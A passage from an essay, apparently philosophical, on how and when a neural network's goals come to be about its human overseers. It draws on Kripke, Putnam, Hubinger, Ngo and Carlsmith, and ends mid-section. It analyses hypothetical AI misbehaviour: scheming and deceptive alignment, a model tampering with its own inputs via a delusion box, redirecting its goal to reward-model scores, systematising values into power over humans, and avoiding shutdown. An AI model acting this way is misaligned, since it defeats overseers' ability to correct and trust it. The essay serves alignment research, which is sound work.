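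### Preferences over experience and goals about the world

A more basic objection to the joint view is that a preference over experiences is not yet a preference about humans or overseers. Amir and colleagues take their definition of a goal from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a paper on when maximising reward can express everything one might mean by a goal. Bowling and colleagues note that goals in this sense "make no reference to the environment". Suppose an agent's camera shows a person resting safely. In one environment the person is there, and in another the camera shows a recording. If the agent receives the same observations and takes the same actions in both, the two experiences are identical, so no preference over experiences can rank the first above the second.

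Bowling and colleagues also require an agent to be indifferent between two policies that lead to the same distribution of experiences. In one of their examples, the policies differ only in a situation that neither ever reaches. Oversight could easily be such a situation. If an overseer never intervenes, a policy that would yield to intervention and one that would resist it produce the same experiences, so they rank equally under the goal in that environment.

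The definition can also make goals appear too early. Bowling and colleagues assume that a rational preference ranks every pair of distributions, including distributions that contain experiences with overseers. By that standard, an agent has preferences that bear on overseers from the start, whatever it represents internally. By Ngo and colleagues' standard, it has no such goal until it represents an outcome that involves overseers. The order therefore depends on how both "goal" and "concept" are defined.

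Defenders of the joint view could reply that real people and recordings seldom produce the same experiences for long, since a person, for instance, can answer new questions. An agent that preferred long experiences with the right kinds of answer would distinguish people from recordings fairly well. This reply is reasonable when the agent can investigate freely, but much less so when it sees little or can control what it sees.

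*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) discusses an extreme case of such control, a "delusion box" that Ring and Orseau devised, which lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses, including an observation of maximum reward. Suppose an agent expects an average reward of 0.8 without the box and 1 with it, and believes with probability $p$ that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and not using it is worth at most $0.8p + (1-p)$. If $p$ is above about 0.83, the agent expects more reward from using the box, whatever happens outside it.

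Hibbard's solution is to base the goal on a model of the world that the agent infers from its experience. Hibbard cares whether the dogs are happy even when they are out of sight, and judges this from a mental picture of them resting in the kitchen. In the mathematics, the agent first finds the model $q$ that best explains its history $h$ of observations and actions. It then considers each possible sequence $z$ of hidden states in that model, and weights its value by how probable it is:

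$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Suppose a real person's safety is worth 1 and a recording is worth 0. After ordinary camera footage, the model might assign a probability of 0.9 to the person being there, so the history is worth 0.9. If the agent has just put a recording in front of the camera, the footage may look the same, but the model's estimate also depends on that action. The probability might then be 0.1, so the history is worth 0.1.

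The formula turns a preference about the world into a preference over experiences, so the two kinds of preference are compatible. But it works only if the model contains something that represents the person. Hibbard recognised that this is awkward for a designer, who has to write the goal before the agent has learned its model. The goal must begin as a specification, such as a description or a set of images, that the agent can later match to something in the model. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

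## The view that a goal can pick out its object by role

A goal picks out its object by role when the object is whatever fits a certain description or stands in a certain causal relation to the agent. For example, in 1888 the London police wanted to catch Jack the Ripper without knowing who he was. Hibbard's specification, which a designer writes before the agent has a model to match it to, is another goal of this kind. If a network can have such goals, it could have one about its overseer while it still knows almost nothing about overseers.

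### Referring to what one doesn't understand

The view draws on work by the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam on how words refer to things. According to an older account, a name refers to whatever uniquely fits the speaker's beliefs about it. In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures from 1970, Kripke grants that a few names work like this. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the orbits of known planets that there must be another. If he named it Neptune before anyone had seen it, the description "the planet that causes these irregularities" fixed what the name referred to. The police used "Jack the Ripper" in the same way, for the man who committed the murders, "whoever he is".

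Kripke argues that most names don't refer by description. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of people, and still refer to Feynman. A description can also fit the wrong person. Suppose someone has heard only that Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but in fact a man called Schmidt did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. The description fits Schmidt, yet the speaker is still talking about Gödel. The lecture notes *Kripke's theory of reference* set out Kripke's alternative, in which someone first names the object by pointing at it or describing it, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. A later speaker can use the name without being able to identify its bearer.

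Putnam (1973) made a similar argument about words for substances. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750, when typical speakers on either planet knew nothing of this chemistry, a person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Yet Putnam holds that "water" referred to H2O for one and to XYZ for the other, and that scientists would have needed about fifty years to discover the difference. What a word refers to therefore depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. This position is called externalism, and the philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now".

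Putnam's argument shows that surroundings can determine which substance a concept is about, but not that someone can want a substance without having any concept of it. It seems to follow from the argument that a thirsty person in 1750 wanted H2O without having a concept of hydrogen. But that person could recognise water, pour it and ask for it by name, and lacked only a theory of what it was made of.

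### Wanting a particular thing or whatever fits

A description can be used once to pick out a thing, or it can continue to determine which thing is meant. In Kripke's account, Le Verrier used a description in the first way when he named Neptune as the planet disturbing the orbits of certain other planets. He could have believed that if Neptune had been knocked off course a million years earlier, some other object might have disturbed those orbits instead. The description would then have fitted that object, but "Neptune" would still refer to Neptune.

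A goal can be about a particular person or about whoever fills a role. Suppose Ann grades a network's answers. The network might acquire the goal of pleasing Ann, or the goal of pleasing whoever grades it, and it behaves the same way under either goal as long as Ann does the grading. If Ben takes over and the network knows this, it will still try to please Ann if it has the first goal, but will try to please Ben if it has the second. Philosophers call the first kind of desire *de re* (about the thing) and the second *de dicto* (about what is said). Experimenters can test for the difference by changing what a network believes about its grader.

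*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that questions some common arguments about AI risk, uses this distinction to define a "corrigibly aligned" model as one that values whatever people value. The essay compares such a model to an ideally pious Christian who wants to value what God values and, knowing the limits of human understanding, studies God's teachings. A goal like this gives an agent a reason to learn more about its object. An agent that had instead fixed on the values people seemed to have early in training would have no such reason to check whether it had understood them correctly. *The Pointers Problem* describes a related task for designers, which is to find a small amount of information that "points at" human values well enough for a system to do its best to learn the rest.

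A description can also fail to match anything. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, and astronomers searched for it for years although it doesn't exist. A description can therefore guide behaviour even when nothing fits it, whereas a causal link needs an actual object at the other end. Conversely, people can pick out the right object with a false description, as they did when they called Venus the morning star. Kripke suggests that a more cautious description may actually pick out the object in such cases. Suppose a network wants to please "the person who grades my answers" and then learns that a program does the grading. Taken strictly, its goal applies to nothing. If the goal was really to please "whatever grades my answers", it applies to the program. The network's behaviour before the discovery might not show which goal it had.

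### Causal links and behaviour

A network can be causally linked to something without having a goal about it. The reward for reaching the coin shaped everything the CoinRun agent learned, yet the agent didn't pursue coins, and one could equally say that its training linked it to the end wall. Likewise, the overseer who watches a tenth of the time affects the agent's weights, but saying that the agent has a goal about the overseer wouldn't explain any of its behavior.

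Putnam's twins raise a more general difficulty. They are alike inside, so they would do the same things in the same situation. Likewise, two networks with identical weights would act alike even if one had trained with a real overseer and the other with a simulated one. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) uses the term "methodological solipsism" for the assumption that a psychological state doesn't depend on the existence of anything outside the person. The two networks have the same goal if this assumption holds for goals, and different goals otherwise, although no behavioural test could tell the networks apart. Making the assumption is more useful than rejecting it for predicting what a network will do.

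Surroundings could still make a difference later. Once chemists can test for H2O, someone on Earth who receives a glass of XYZ may conclude that it was never water, because people use "water" for the same stuff that is in their rivers. This conclusion depends on the speaker's willingness to be corrected by samples, and a network would need something similar for its goal to follow the real nature of its object.

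### Whether language models refer

Language models have something closer to Kripke's chain, since they learn words from text by people who used those words to refer to things. Researchers dispute whether this is enough. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) distinguishes inferential semantics, the relations between expressions (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), from referential semantics, the relation between words and things. Søgaard finds five positions in the literature. The last column of the table adds what each would imply for a goal about overseers.

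| Position | Do the model's states refer to outside things? | Implication for a goal about overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | The model can write about overseers, but none of its goals is about them |
| Inferential semantics only | No | The model can infer that overseers shut systems down, but nothing ties its goal to real overseers |
| Reference through a world model | Yes, if its representations are organised like the things they represent | A fairly developed concept has to come first |
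| Reference through communicative chains | Yes, because its words come from people who used them to refer | The goal could be about overseers while the model knows little about them |
| Reference in chatbots only | Only after training on human feedback | The goal can't come before feedback training, even if pretraining supplied all the relevant knowledge |

In favour of the world-model position, Søgaard notes that researchers can match words across two languages without a dictionary, because models arrange their representations of the two languages in similar ways. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax and inferential semantics. But the result would also fit a model that had learned only how words relate to each other, as long as those relations are similar in both languages. Søgaard concludes only that there is evidence for "weak" reference, meaning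 reference to some representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

Søgaard objects to the chatbot-only position on the grounds that feedback training might leave a model unchanged because it was already optimal. The model before training and the chatbot after it would then be identical, yet the position implies that only the chatbot's words would refer to anything. Someone who accepts Putnam's verdict on the twins could accept this too. A similar difference between the models' goals is harder to accept, since the two models would do exactly the same things.

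Søgaard himself holds that world models naturally fix the reference of some concepts, such as colours, while communicative chains fix the reference of others, such as proper names. On this view, a model could refer to a particular company while knowing little more than its name. Referring to the company still wouldn't amount to having a goal, because a model can refer to something without ever choosing actions for its sake. An agent that learns in a maze without any words has no communicative chain to fix reference.

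### "X, whatever that turns out to mean"

A network that starts with a rough goal might refine it as it learns, though it may need special machinery to do so. This question came up in a discussion of Wheaton's argument that training only needs to direct a pretrained model toward concepts it already has. A commenter asked how well the model must first understand the intended goal. If it must understand the goal very well, a model with a rough understanding is pursuing a proxy. The commenter thought the disagreement depended on how complicated the circuitry for "X, whatever that turns out to mean" is compared with the circuitry for X itself.

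In the commenter's example, X is reward over the next hour or so. A more precise goal, X′, is reward as a textbook defines it, discounted at a specific rate, for one specific model. A model early in training might start with X and move to X′ as its concepts improve, provided it doesn't pursue X in ways that interfere with this process. The commenter thought Wheaton's story was plausible if minds can easily work like this. If the move to X′ requires something messy and complicated, the model may keep the crude X for good, or make it precise in a way people didn't intend.

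The second possibility is real, because X can be made precise in more than one way. Suppose the model can get 10 points of reward in 50 minutes or 14 points in 70 minutes. If "the next hour or so" becomes a strict limit of 60 minutes, the model takes the 10 points. If it becomes a discount that halves the value of reward every hour, the 10 points are worth about 5.6 and the 14 points about 6.2, so the model waits. One of these can be what X "turns out to mean" only if the model treats something outside its present concept, such as the textbook, as the authority.

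Wheaton replied that the model doesn't need to represent any such clause. Its goal only has to be its best current estimate of what training is for, and the goal will change as the estimate improves. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton repeats this reply with the example of a model that learns to follow directions unless they violate ethical norms. The model is wrong about some of the norms but can't tell its own version of the goal from the intended one, so it has no reason to fake good behaviour. When its mistakes reduce its reward, gradient descent corrects its concept of the norms. By contrast, a model that wants paperclips has a separate concept of what its trainers want, and can improve that concept while its goal stays the same.

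The goal could change without an extra clause, as a small calculation shows. Let $f$ be the model's estimate of how acceptable a request is, and suppose the score for complying includes the term $2f$. For a borderline request with $f = 0.9$, this term adds 1.8 to the score. If training corrects the concept so that $f$ falls to 0.2, the term adds only 0.4, although the weight of 2 hasn't changed. But the model might instead learn the better concept as a separate variable $g$, which is 0.2 for this request, while $f$ stays at 0.9. The old concept then still adds 1.8, as in the commenter's alternative. This could happen if the crude concept remains useful for something else. For instance, a language model needs the loose everyday notion of harm to predict what people write, even after it has learned a developer's stricter definition.

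Wheaton thought that gradient descent was more likely to improve the old concept than to build a new one and switch the goal to it, because a small step towards a new concept brings no immediate benefit. This is a good reason if the new concept doesn't exist yet. But if the model has already learned the new concept $g$ for some other purpose, even a slight connection from $g$ to the action immediately helps on requests that the old concept gets wrong, so the goal may shift to $g$.

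Wheaton's mechanism also differs from a goal by role because gradient descent moves the concept towards whatever earns reward. If graders regularly reward flattery, the model's concept of a good answer will come to include flattery, whereas a model that wanted "what the developers intend, whatever that is" would have a reason to allow for the graders' mistakes. The commenter also raised the problem of biased graders. Wheaton sets aside models that aim directly at reward, since the argument concerns only deceptive alignment. Once training ends, gradient descent no longer corrects the model, and only a model that regards its present understanding as provisional would go on refining its goal.

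### What a role requires

Describing an object by its role also requires concepts, and these can't be defined only in terms of each other. Kripke discusses this problem for names. One can pick out Cicero as the man who denounced Catiline, but only with some independent way of picking out Catiline. If Catiline is just the man whom Cicero denounced, the description fits any two people of whom one denounced the other. "Whatever the grader rewards" has the same problem. If the grader is whatever gives rewards, and rewards are whatever the grader gives, the description fits a shopkeeper giving change as well as it fits a training program. The network needs an independent concept of at least the grader or the rewards.

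Wheaton, commenting as DavidW, makes a similar point about the loss. Training computes the loss only after the network has produced its output, and the loss isn't part of the network's input. To aim explicitly at a low loss, a network would first have to form a concept of that calculation. It is more likely to manage this in reinforcement learning, where prompts may contain a lot of information about the training environment.

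Take the goal of obeying "whoever can switch me off". A network with this goal must already represent several things:

- For "me", it needs a variable that distinguishes this system from others. A language model may know that people switch computers off without registering that this applies to it.
- For "switch off", it needs to represent a condition in which it no longer acts, as opposed to the end of a task. It can't observe this condition from the inside, so it has to predict it or learn about it from what happens to other systems.
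- For "can", it needs to represent an ability. A supervisor who never touches the switch can still use it, so the network has to predict what would happen if the supervisor did.
- For "whoever", it needs a place in its computation that different candidates can fill, and some idea of what sort of thing the candidates are.

The role view is right that the network doesn't need to know the person's name, appearance, employer or motives, or how the switch works. A language model instructed to report to "the current shift supervisor" can act on that instruction before it finds out who the supervisor is, but only because it already understands shifts and supervisors. A goal that picks out a person by role therefore still depends on prior concepts, namely the ones used to describe the role.

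For an agent that learns from reward alone, "can" may be the hardest part of "the people who can switch me off" to learn. If nobody switches the agent off during training, its experience may not distinguish the people who could from the people who couldn't. Pretrained language models have read about switches and the people in charge of them, so "me" is more likely to be the difficult part for them.

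Some roles require much less of the agent. A newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, and to do this it needs little more than a way to detect motion. Even pointing at a thing and wanting "that" requires something inside the agent that responds to the thing. A simple network might be able to use the role "the thing after which rewards stop". This role would fit an off switch, but also a deadly enemy or the end of a level. The network's goal would therefore concern people who can switch it off only if, in its environment, those people happened to be the thing after which rewards stop.

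## The view that early goals are crude proxies, later replaced or reinterpreted

A network that has learned to avoid "the thing after which rewards stop" may later come to represent the people who can switch it off. On the view that early goals are crude proxies, "avoiding shutdown" describes only the later goal, because the early one was about something simpler. It would therefore be a mistake to look back at the network's training and say that it had the goal of avoiding shutdown all along.

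Suppose a cleaning robot loses reward whenever it bumps into a person. Early in training, it may learn to slow down near anything tall and warm. It slows down for a standing adult and for a radiator, but not for a child lying on the floor. Much later it has a concept of a person, so it slows down for the child and passes the radiator at full speed. Nothing in the early robot favoured people over radiators. If the trainers had penalised collisions with radiators instead, the same early tendency could have developed into a goal about radiators. This counts against the view, which an engineer might hold, that the robot cared about people from the beginning and just had a poor idea of them.

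There are good reasons to expect early goals to be crude proxies. Reward can strengthen only the features that a network already has, at least faintly, and early features are crude. Simple targets also tend to be easier to learn, and Langosco and colleagues add that complex environments are full of proxies. Whether a network learns a proxy instead of the intended goal depends mostly on which solutions its design and training algorithm favour. In an example from Evan Hubinger's talk on deceptive alignment, a network learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and is then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped. It sorts them by colour, although sorting by shape would have worked equally well in training.

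The view fits agents that learn from reward alone better than it fits pretrained language models. A pretrained model might still start with a crude goal, but not because it lacks a better concept.

### From a coin detector to a pointer

In a talk, Hubinger described how crude goals could give way to better ones. His account assumes that training eventually becomes so thorough that a model can do well only if it understands what its developers want. In CoinRun, for example, developers would move the coin around until running to the right no longer worked. The account also assumes that the order in which a model acquires its parts affects where training ends up. Hubinger thought it slightly more likely that training finds much the same simple solution whatever happens early on, in which case the early proxies would have no lasting effect.

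At first, the model learns a collection of proxies, which might include a tendency to go right and a coin detector whose output influences its actions. The detector makes mistakes, perhaps because it responds to anything round and gold. Meanwhile, the model builds a world model, which comes to contain a more accurate concept of a coin because the model needs one to plan well. Later the world model also includes facts about the training process, such as that it runs on a computer and rewards the model for collecting coins.

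Hubinger expects the world model to improve faster than the proxies. While the coin is always at the right-hand end, a better coin detector improves the agent's score very little. Harder levels reveal the detector's mistakes, but each correction still brings a smaller gain than the last. Finding something that correlates with success at a difficult task is also fairly easy, but learning enough about the world to succeed is much harder. Hubinger points out that developers spend far more computation on pretraining, which mostly improves the world model, than on the later training that shapes the model's goals. An agent that explores can also improve its world model through its own efforts, whereas only gradient descent improves its proxies.

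These reasons are weaker if the training objective is simple. A model that only has to predict text might acquire a perfect proxy for that objective early on. A better world model also might not include the training process. Hubinger answered that language models have to predict papers about machine learning, and that agents acting in the world need to understand their own situation to plan well. He was unsure when knowledge of the training process would become useful enough for a model trained only on text to acquire it.

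If the world model does get ahead, it contains more information about what training rewards than the proxies do. Hubinger calls this gap an overhang. The model performs worse than its knowledge would allow, so gradient descent favours any small change that lets its actions depend on that knowledge. A new circuit can begin to read the target from the world model. This circuit gradually displaces the old proxies, until the model acts on a pointer to the target instead. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), an earlier paper with Hubinger as first author, calls a model of this kind corrigibly aligned. An internally aligned model has the training objective built into its goal.

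A small calculation, which is not Hubinger's, shows how the handover could work. Let $m$ be 1 when the world model represents a coin ahead and −1 when it doesn't, and assume that it is always right. Let $d$ be 1 when the crude detector responds and −1 when it doesn't. The network gives the action "approach" the score

$$s = a\,d + b\,m$$

and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(m - s)^2$, so the score ought to match the real presence of a coin. Let $c$ be the average of $d \times m$, which is 0.6 if the detector is right 80% of the time. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on the average loss gives

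$$a \leftarrow a + 0.1\,(c - a - c\,b), \qquad b \leftarrow b + 0.1\,(1 - b - c\,a)$$

Before the world model has a concept of a coin, only the detector can affect the score, and the detector's weight $a$ settles at $c$. When the concept becomes available, its weight $b$ starts at zero.

| How often the detector is wrong | Step at which $b$ exceeds $a$ | Step at which $a$ falls below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
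| 20% | 12 | 51 |
| 10% | 30 | 109 |
| 2.5% | 134 | 455 |
| Never | Never | Never |

The change is gradual, and every step reduces the loss. But it takes much longer when the proxy is good, and it doesn't happen at all when the proxy is never wrong in training, since the network then has no error to correct. So the diminishing returns that help create the overhang also slow its removal. Hubinger's account depends on training being thorough enough to keep exposing the proxy's mistakes.

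Someone in Hubinger's audience asked whether replacing the detector corrects the model's earlier misunderstanding of the training process. Hubinger replied that the proxies were errors of a sort, but not about the training process, because early in training the model "doesn't even know that there is a training process". It had those proxies only because of how it was structured at the time. This is the main reason for denying that the early goal was about training or oversight. The same reasoning applies to the name "coin detector". If the detector responds equally to coins and gold buttons, nothing in it makes it a detector of coins, and people call its response to buttons a mistake because they know what the training rewards.

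### Whether the old proxies disappear

The pointer may not be the easiest way to close the gap, because it has to pick out the right thing in the world model. Hubinger lists several things it might pick out instead, such as whatever a particular computer stores or whatever the head of the company wants. A duckling, for instance, follows a human if a human hatched it. Learning later what a mother is wouldn't change this, because its goal was never defined in terms of mothers. Hubinger therefore thinks correcting a pointer could take a long time.

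Hubinger thinks gradient descent would more likely keep the crude proxies and extend them into the future. Once the model has the goal of getting gold coins over all time, its knowledge of what the developers want affects its behaviour straight away. Here the long-term goal forms after the model understands training, whereas in the gold-coin story at the beginning it formed before.

Joe Carlsmith raises a difficulty for this in *Scheming AIs*. Gradient descent would require that caring about coins for slightly longer slightly increases reward, and it isn't clear that it would. The growing pointer in the calculation doesn't have this problem. Carlsmith also doesn't see why the path to a good pointer has to be long, since gradient descent might move directly towards a goal that earns full reward.

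The old proxies also contain skills, which is another reason to doubt that they simply fade. Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022) describes an agent that begins with many separate heuristics, which are simple rules connecting something in the world to an action. At first each heuristic has its own world knowledge, so the information one circuit uses to recognize cats isn't available to the circuit for mice. The agent later pools this knowledge in a common world model and acquires a general ability to search for plans. Connecting this search directly to the training objective would bypass the heuristics and lose what they encode about how to act. Ruthenis concludes that gradient descent wouldn't make this change, even if the world model already represented the objective.

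The heuristics first supply the search with problems to solve. The agent then works out what each heuristic tends to achieve and combines these results into an overall goal. A heuristic that plays chess, for example, is easy to summarise as aiming to win at chess, whatever reward originally produced it. The later goal is therefore built from the earlier ones, although it may contain concepts that none of them used. This objection is strongest against a sudden switch. If the pointer gains influence gradually, the network can keep using an old skill for as long as it improves the score.

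### From curiosity to power

Richard Ngo also thinks that later goals can be built out of earlier ones. In *Value systematization* (2023), he describes how an agent learns to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo uses "value" to mean a concept that the agent treats as desirable in itself. He compares the process to the way Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. Utilitarians have similarly treated many separate moral intuitions as ways of increasing welfare.

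Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, the preservation of existing values and goals. Neural networks are known to favour simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Conservatism could arise because gradient descent takes small steps, or because a network's early layers can be harder to change than its later ones. How the two will balance is an open question. Ngo notes that people feel a strong urge to systematise their moral views but rarely their tastes in food, and expects AI systems to systematise their values less than people do.

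In one of Ngo's examples, a model that values curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources might systematise these into "gaining power over the world". Ngo doesn't spell out the steps, but they could go as follows. Training rewards the model for looking into unfamiliar files, requesting useful software and keeping some of its budget in reserve, and the model comes to value each of these separately. Its world model also acquires a concept of power, roughly the ability to bring about many different outcomes, because this helps it predict what governments and companies will do. Knowledge, tools and money all increase power, so valuing power can produce most of the behaviour that used to depend on the three narrower values.

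The change would affect how the model behaves in new situations. It would lose the reason that curiosity gave it to learn useless facts, and gain a reason to seek influence over the people who hand out the tools, which none of the three earlier values required. Its goal would now involve controlling humans, although its earlier values concerned files, software and budgets.

Saying that the model wanted power all along would also hide the other ways its values could have developed. Ngo suggests that obedience could combine with human morality to become a desire to do what people would have wanted in ideal circumstances, or with a desire to appear trustworthy to become a desire for high reward. So the same early value could become part of quite different goals. The example supports the proxy view less well for resources, because a model that values stockpiling them already has some concept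 of a resource. A defender of the view would have to point to an earlier stage, when the model only tended to keep particular things.

How simple a new value is depends on the concepts that the model already uses. Ngo remarks that it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. Likewise, power is a simple value only for a model that already has a concept of power. Systematisation therefore explains how a goal could come to involve a concept that the model learned after its original goals, but the new goal can't form before that concept.

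A commenter on Ngo's post saw no reason for an agent with several values to replace them with a simpler one. The agent could use the simpler value as a shortcut for quick decisions and keep checking the results against its original values. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague for this. Someone who values honesty may have no settled view about what counts as lying, and a broader value can settle the question. Another commenter pointed out that people can also handle such cases by adding exceptions to their rules, much as chess players refine their judgement through experience. A network could do the same, which would make its values more complicated instead of simpler.

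Carlsmith is also sceptical about curiosity and power as starting points. They may be useful in many training episodes, but this doesn't mean training rewards a model for pursuing them after the episode ends. Developers could also include episodes that penalise seeking power. A model that doesn't yet understand training would seek power anyway, and the penalty would weaken that tendency. Carlsmith concedes that developers might not think of every goal they should discourage, or know when a model begins to understand its situation. A pretrained model may already be close to that point.

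### When a broad value becomes narrower

Values can also become more specific, which Ngo calls value concretisation. Suppose a model values acquiring resources in general, and developers then train it in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing money now earns as much reward as valuing resources. If money is the simpler target, the broader value may disappear as training continues. Ngo compares this to people who set out to have a successful career and end up caring mainly about particular ambitions.

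So a crude early goal isn't necessarily narrow. A network might begin with a vague tendency to accumulate things and later come to pursue only money. Describing its early goal as a desire for money would again attribute the later goal to the earlier stage.

Concretisation could also remove goals that rarely affect what a model does. Weight decay shrinks even weights that receive no gradient. At 0.1% per step, such a weight would halve in about 700 steps. Ngo suggests that this might work against deception. A model that behaves well only to serve a hidden goal has to represent that goal and work out what it requires, and valuing good behaviour directly might be simpler. But if the model's good behaviour results from reasoning about the hidden goal, the weights involved affect the loss, so training would tend to preserve them.

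### Goals that are already close to the reward process

Carlsmith considers a model that has just come to understand its situation. Its goal at that point probably earns less than the maximum reward, so training will continue to change it. Many different goals would earn the maximum, and Carlsmith asks which of them is "nearest" to the current goal, in the sense of being easiest for gradient descent to reach.

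Earlier training has already pushed the model toward what training rewards. A model that learned to collect round gold things might need only a small correction to collect gold coins. Another might have the goal of collecting gold things but sometimes pass them up out of curiosity. If all the gold things in training are coins, removing the curiosity is enough for this model to get the maximum reward, even though its goal isn't quite what the developers intended.

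Carlsmith's suggestion about human approval is the example most relevant to oversight. Many developers train language models on the judgements of human raters, often through a reward model, a second network that learns to predict those judgements. A language model might acquire a goal like human approval before it has any concept of this process. When it learns how its training works, a small change could redirect the goal towards the raters' judgements or the reward model's scores. It would then choose an answer that the reward model scored more highly over one that pleased the user, where previously it would have done the reverse. An observer who saw the model only during training, where approval and high scores nearly always went together, might think that high scores had been its goal from the beginning.

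Carlsmith doesn't conclude that such changes are the most likely ones, because a very large number of long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, and one of those might be even closer to its current goal. If Bob has ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of home, the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese, even if the Mexican ones are just as close on average. But the Chinese restaurants might all be in the same distant neighbourhood. Similarly, if a model cares only about the current episode, every scheming goal requires it to start caring about what happens afterwards. If that step is difficult, all those goals are far from its current one, no matter how many there are.

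It also matters how a network holds its goal. In some discussions, the goal sits in a separate slot whose contents training can easily swap. If the goal is instead spread over a tangle of heuristics and habits of attention that all concern the current episode, redirecting the whole tangle towards the distant future would be hard. Redirecting it from round gold things to gold coins would be much easier. So the messier the network, the more Carlsmith's argument favours a modest change. The argument's weak point is that Carlsmith has no independent way to measure nearness. The nearest change is whichever one gradient descent would in fact make, so the argument relies on intuitions about which changes are easy.

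### Refinement, replacement and reinterpretation

Hubinger, Ngo and Carlsmith make arguments about what training would tend to do, and none of them measured a goal as it changed. Ngo agrees that value systematisation is very speculative. Hubinger mentions that researchers had found coin detectors connected to the actions of game-playing agents, which is evidence that networks contain such proxies. But when asked in 2022 whether anyone knew how to extract a model's proxies or its world model, Hubinger said that nobody did. The accounts also describe different kinds of change, which have different implications for whether an early goal was about humans.

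In refinement, the same internal variable continues to guide the network's actions but comes to track the target more accurately. The cleaning robot's detector for tall, warm things might gradually stop responding to radiators and start responding to children on the floor. Hubinger describes refinement as a possible path for training, in which the proxies become perfect before the model understands how its training works, but he considers this unlikely for complicated objectives. Carlsmith gives the example of a model whose slightly wrong concept of honesty improves until it matches the human one. This is the case where it is most reasonable to say that the early goal was about people, because the same mechanism lasts throughout. But the detector became more accurate through further training, and penalties for hitting radiators would have changed it in a different direction.

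When a goal is replaced, the network's actions come to depend on a different variable, and the old one loses its influence. Hubinger's pointer is an example. The robot might learn a separate concept of a person and use that to decide when to slow down, while keeping the old detector to find its way around by the radiators. In that case, the robot never had a single goal that was first crude and later about people. Carlsmith's redirection from human approval to the reward model's scores is a smaller replacement, since the two targets are closely related. Ngo's systematisation can also end in replacement. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, and then lies whenever it is useful.

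An agent reinterprets a goal when a change in its ontology changes what the goal applies to. A commenter on *which values are stable under ontology*, an earlier post by Ngo, observed that people didn't stop valuing each other when they learned that a person is a collection of atoms and not an immortal soul. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers the formal problem of carrying a goal over to a new ontology that lacks the goal's original terms. Ngo describes reinterpretation as part of systematisation, because a broader concept can change how an agent understands narrower ones, as Darwin's theory changed what biologists meant by an organism's fitness.

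Ngo and a commenter disagreed about when this amounts to a change of values. The commenter imagined someone who wants a particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute, and argued that if the person already understood that gear correctly, learning what the rest of the machine does would give them no reason to want anything different. Ngo replied that the person might switch from caring about that piece of metal to caring about whichever gear drives the piston, especially if the gear's material is constantly renewed, which makes it hard to say what counts as the same gear. The commenter thought the person would only have discovered what they had valued all along.

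For a network, this is partly a question about its internal workings. Suppose the robot begins to model its surroundings as lasting objects instead of momentary shapes, and a person crouches behind a sofa, so that the robot no longer sees anything tall or warm. If a variable that tracked the person was already making the robot slow down, the better world model just lets it locate that person. If the robot had been responding only to the shape, nothing in its earlier goal determines whether it should slow down now.

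## Whether the early goal settles what the later goal will be

Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to keep the number on a wall counter high. A clerk raises the counter whenever a crate goes onto the shelves and lowers it whenever one leaves. Early in training, the robot's network represents the number and some movements that tend to raise it, but it has no concept of stock or of the clerk. Later it learns both concepts. "Keep the counter high" could then become a goal about resources (have plenty of crates), become a goal about a person (get the clerk to keep raising the counter), or remain a goal about the number.

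If a crude goal has only one natural continuation in a richer ontology, anyone who knew the goal and the new ontology could have worked out the later goal in advance. In a sense, the later goal would already have been there, which would favour the view that a goal can pick out its object by role. If there are several natural continuations, something else, such as later rewards or chance, must determine which one develops, and the proxy view is right to treat the later goal as new.

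The researcher Stuart Armstrong gives examples of both kinds of case from the history of science in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). The Newtonian concept of energy had one clear successor in relativity. The everyday idea of temperature had two: the quantity that physicists define through energy and entropy, and the sensation of heat that neuroscientists study. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in physics. Armstrong warns that physics may be a misleading guide, because its underlying laws turned out to be surprisingly simple and physicists may have discarded other possible successors.

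### Ontological crises

An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology in which its goal is no longer well defined. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that many of their motives no longer make sense. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the problem as the things an agent values turning out not to be part of better models of the world.

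In his 2011 paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal depends on the movement of atoms, so if it adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has an obvious way to evaluate a state. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the crisis, since those inputs stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because the agent might manipulate its inputs, as it could with the delusion box.

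Keeping the agent's original ontology doesn't help either. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an agent that wants diamonds and can only believe in universes made of classical atoms. After seeing the results of quantum experiments, it would conclude that a giant computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what it sees. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer and place no value on the diamonds that people know.

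### De Blanc's translation

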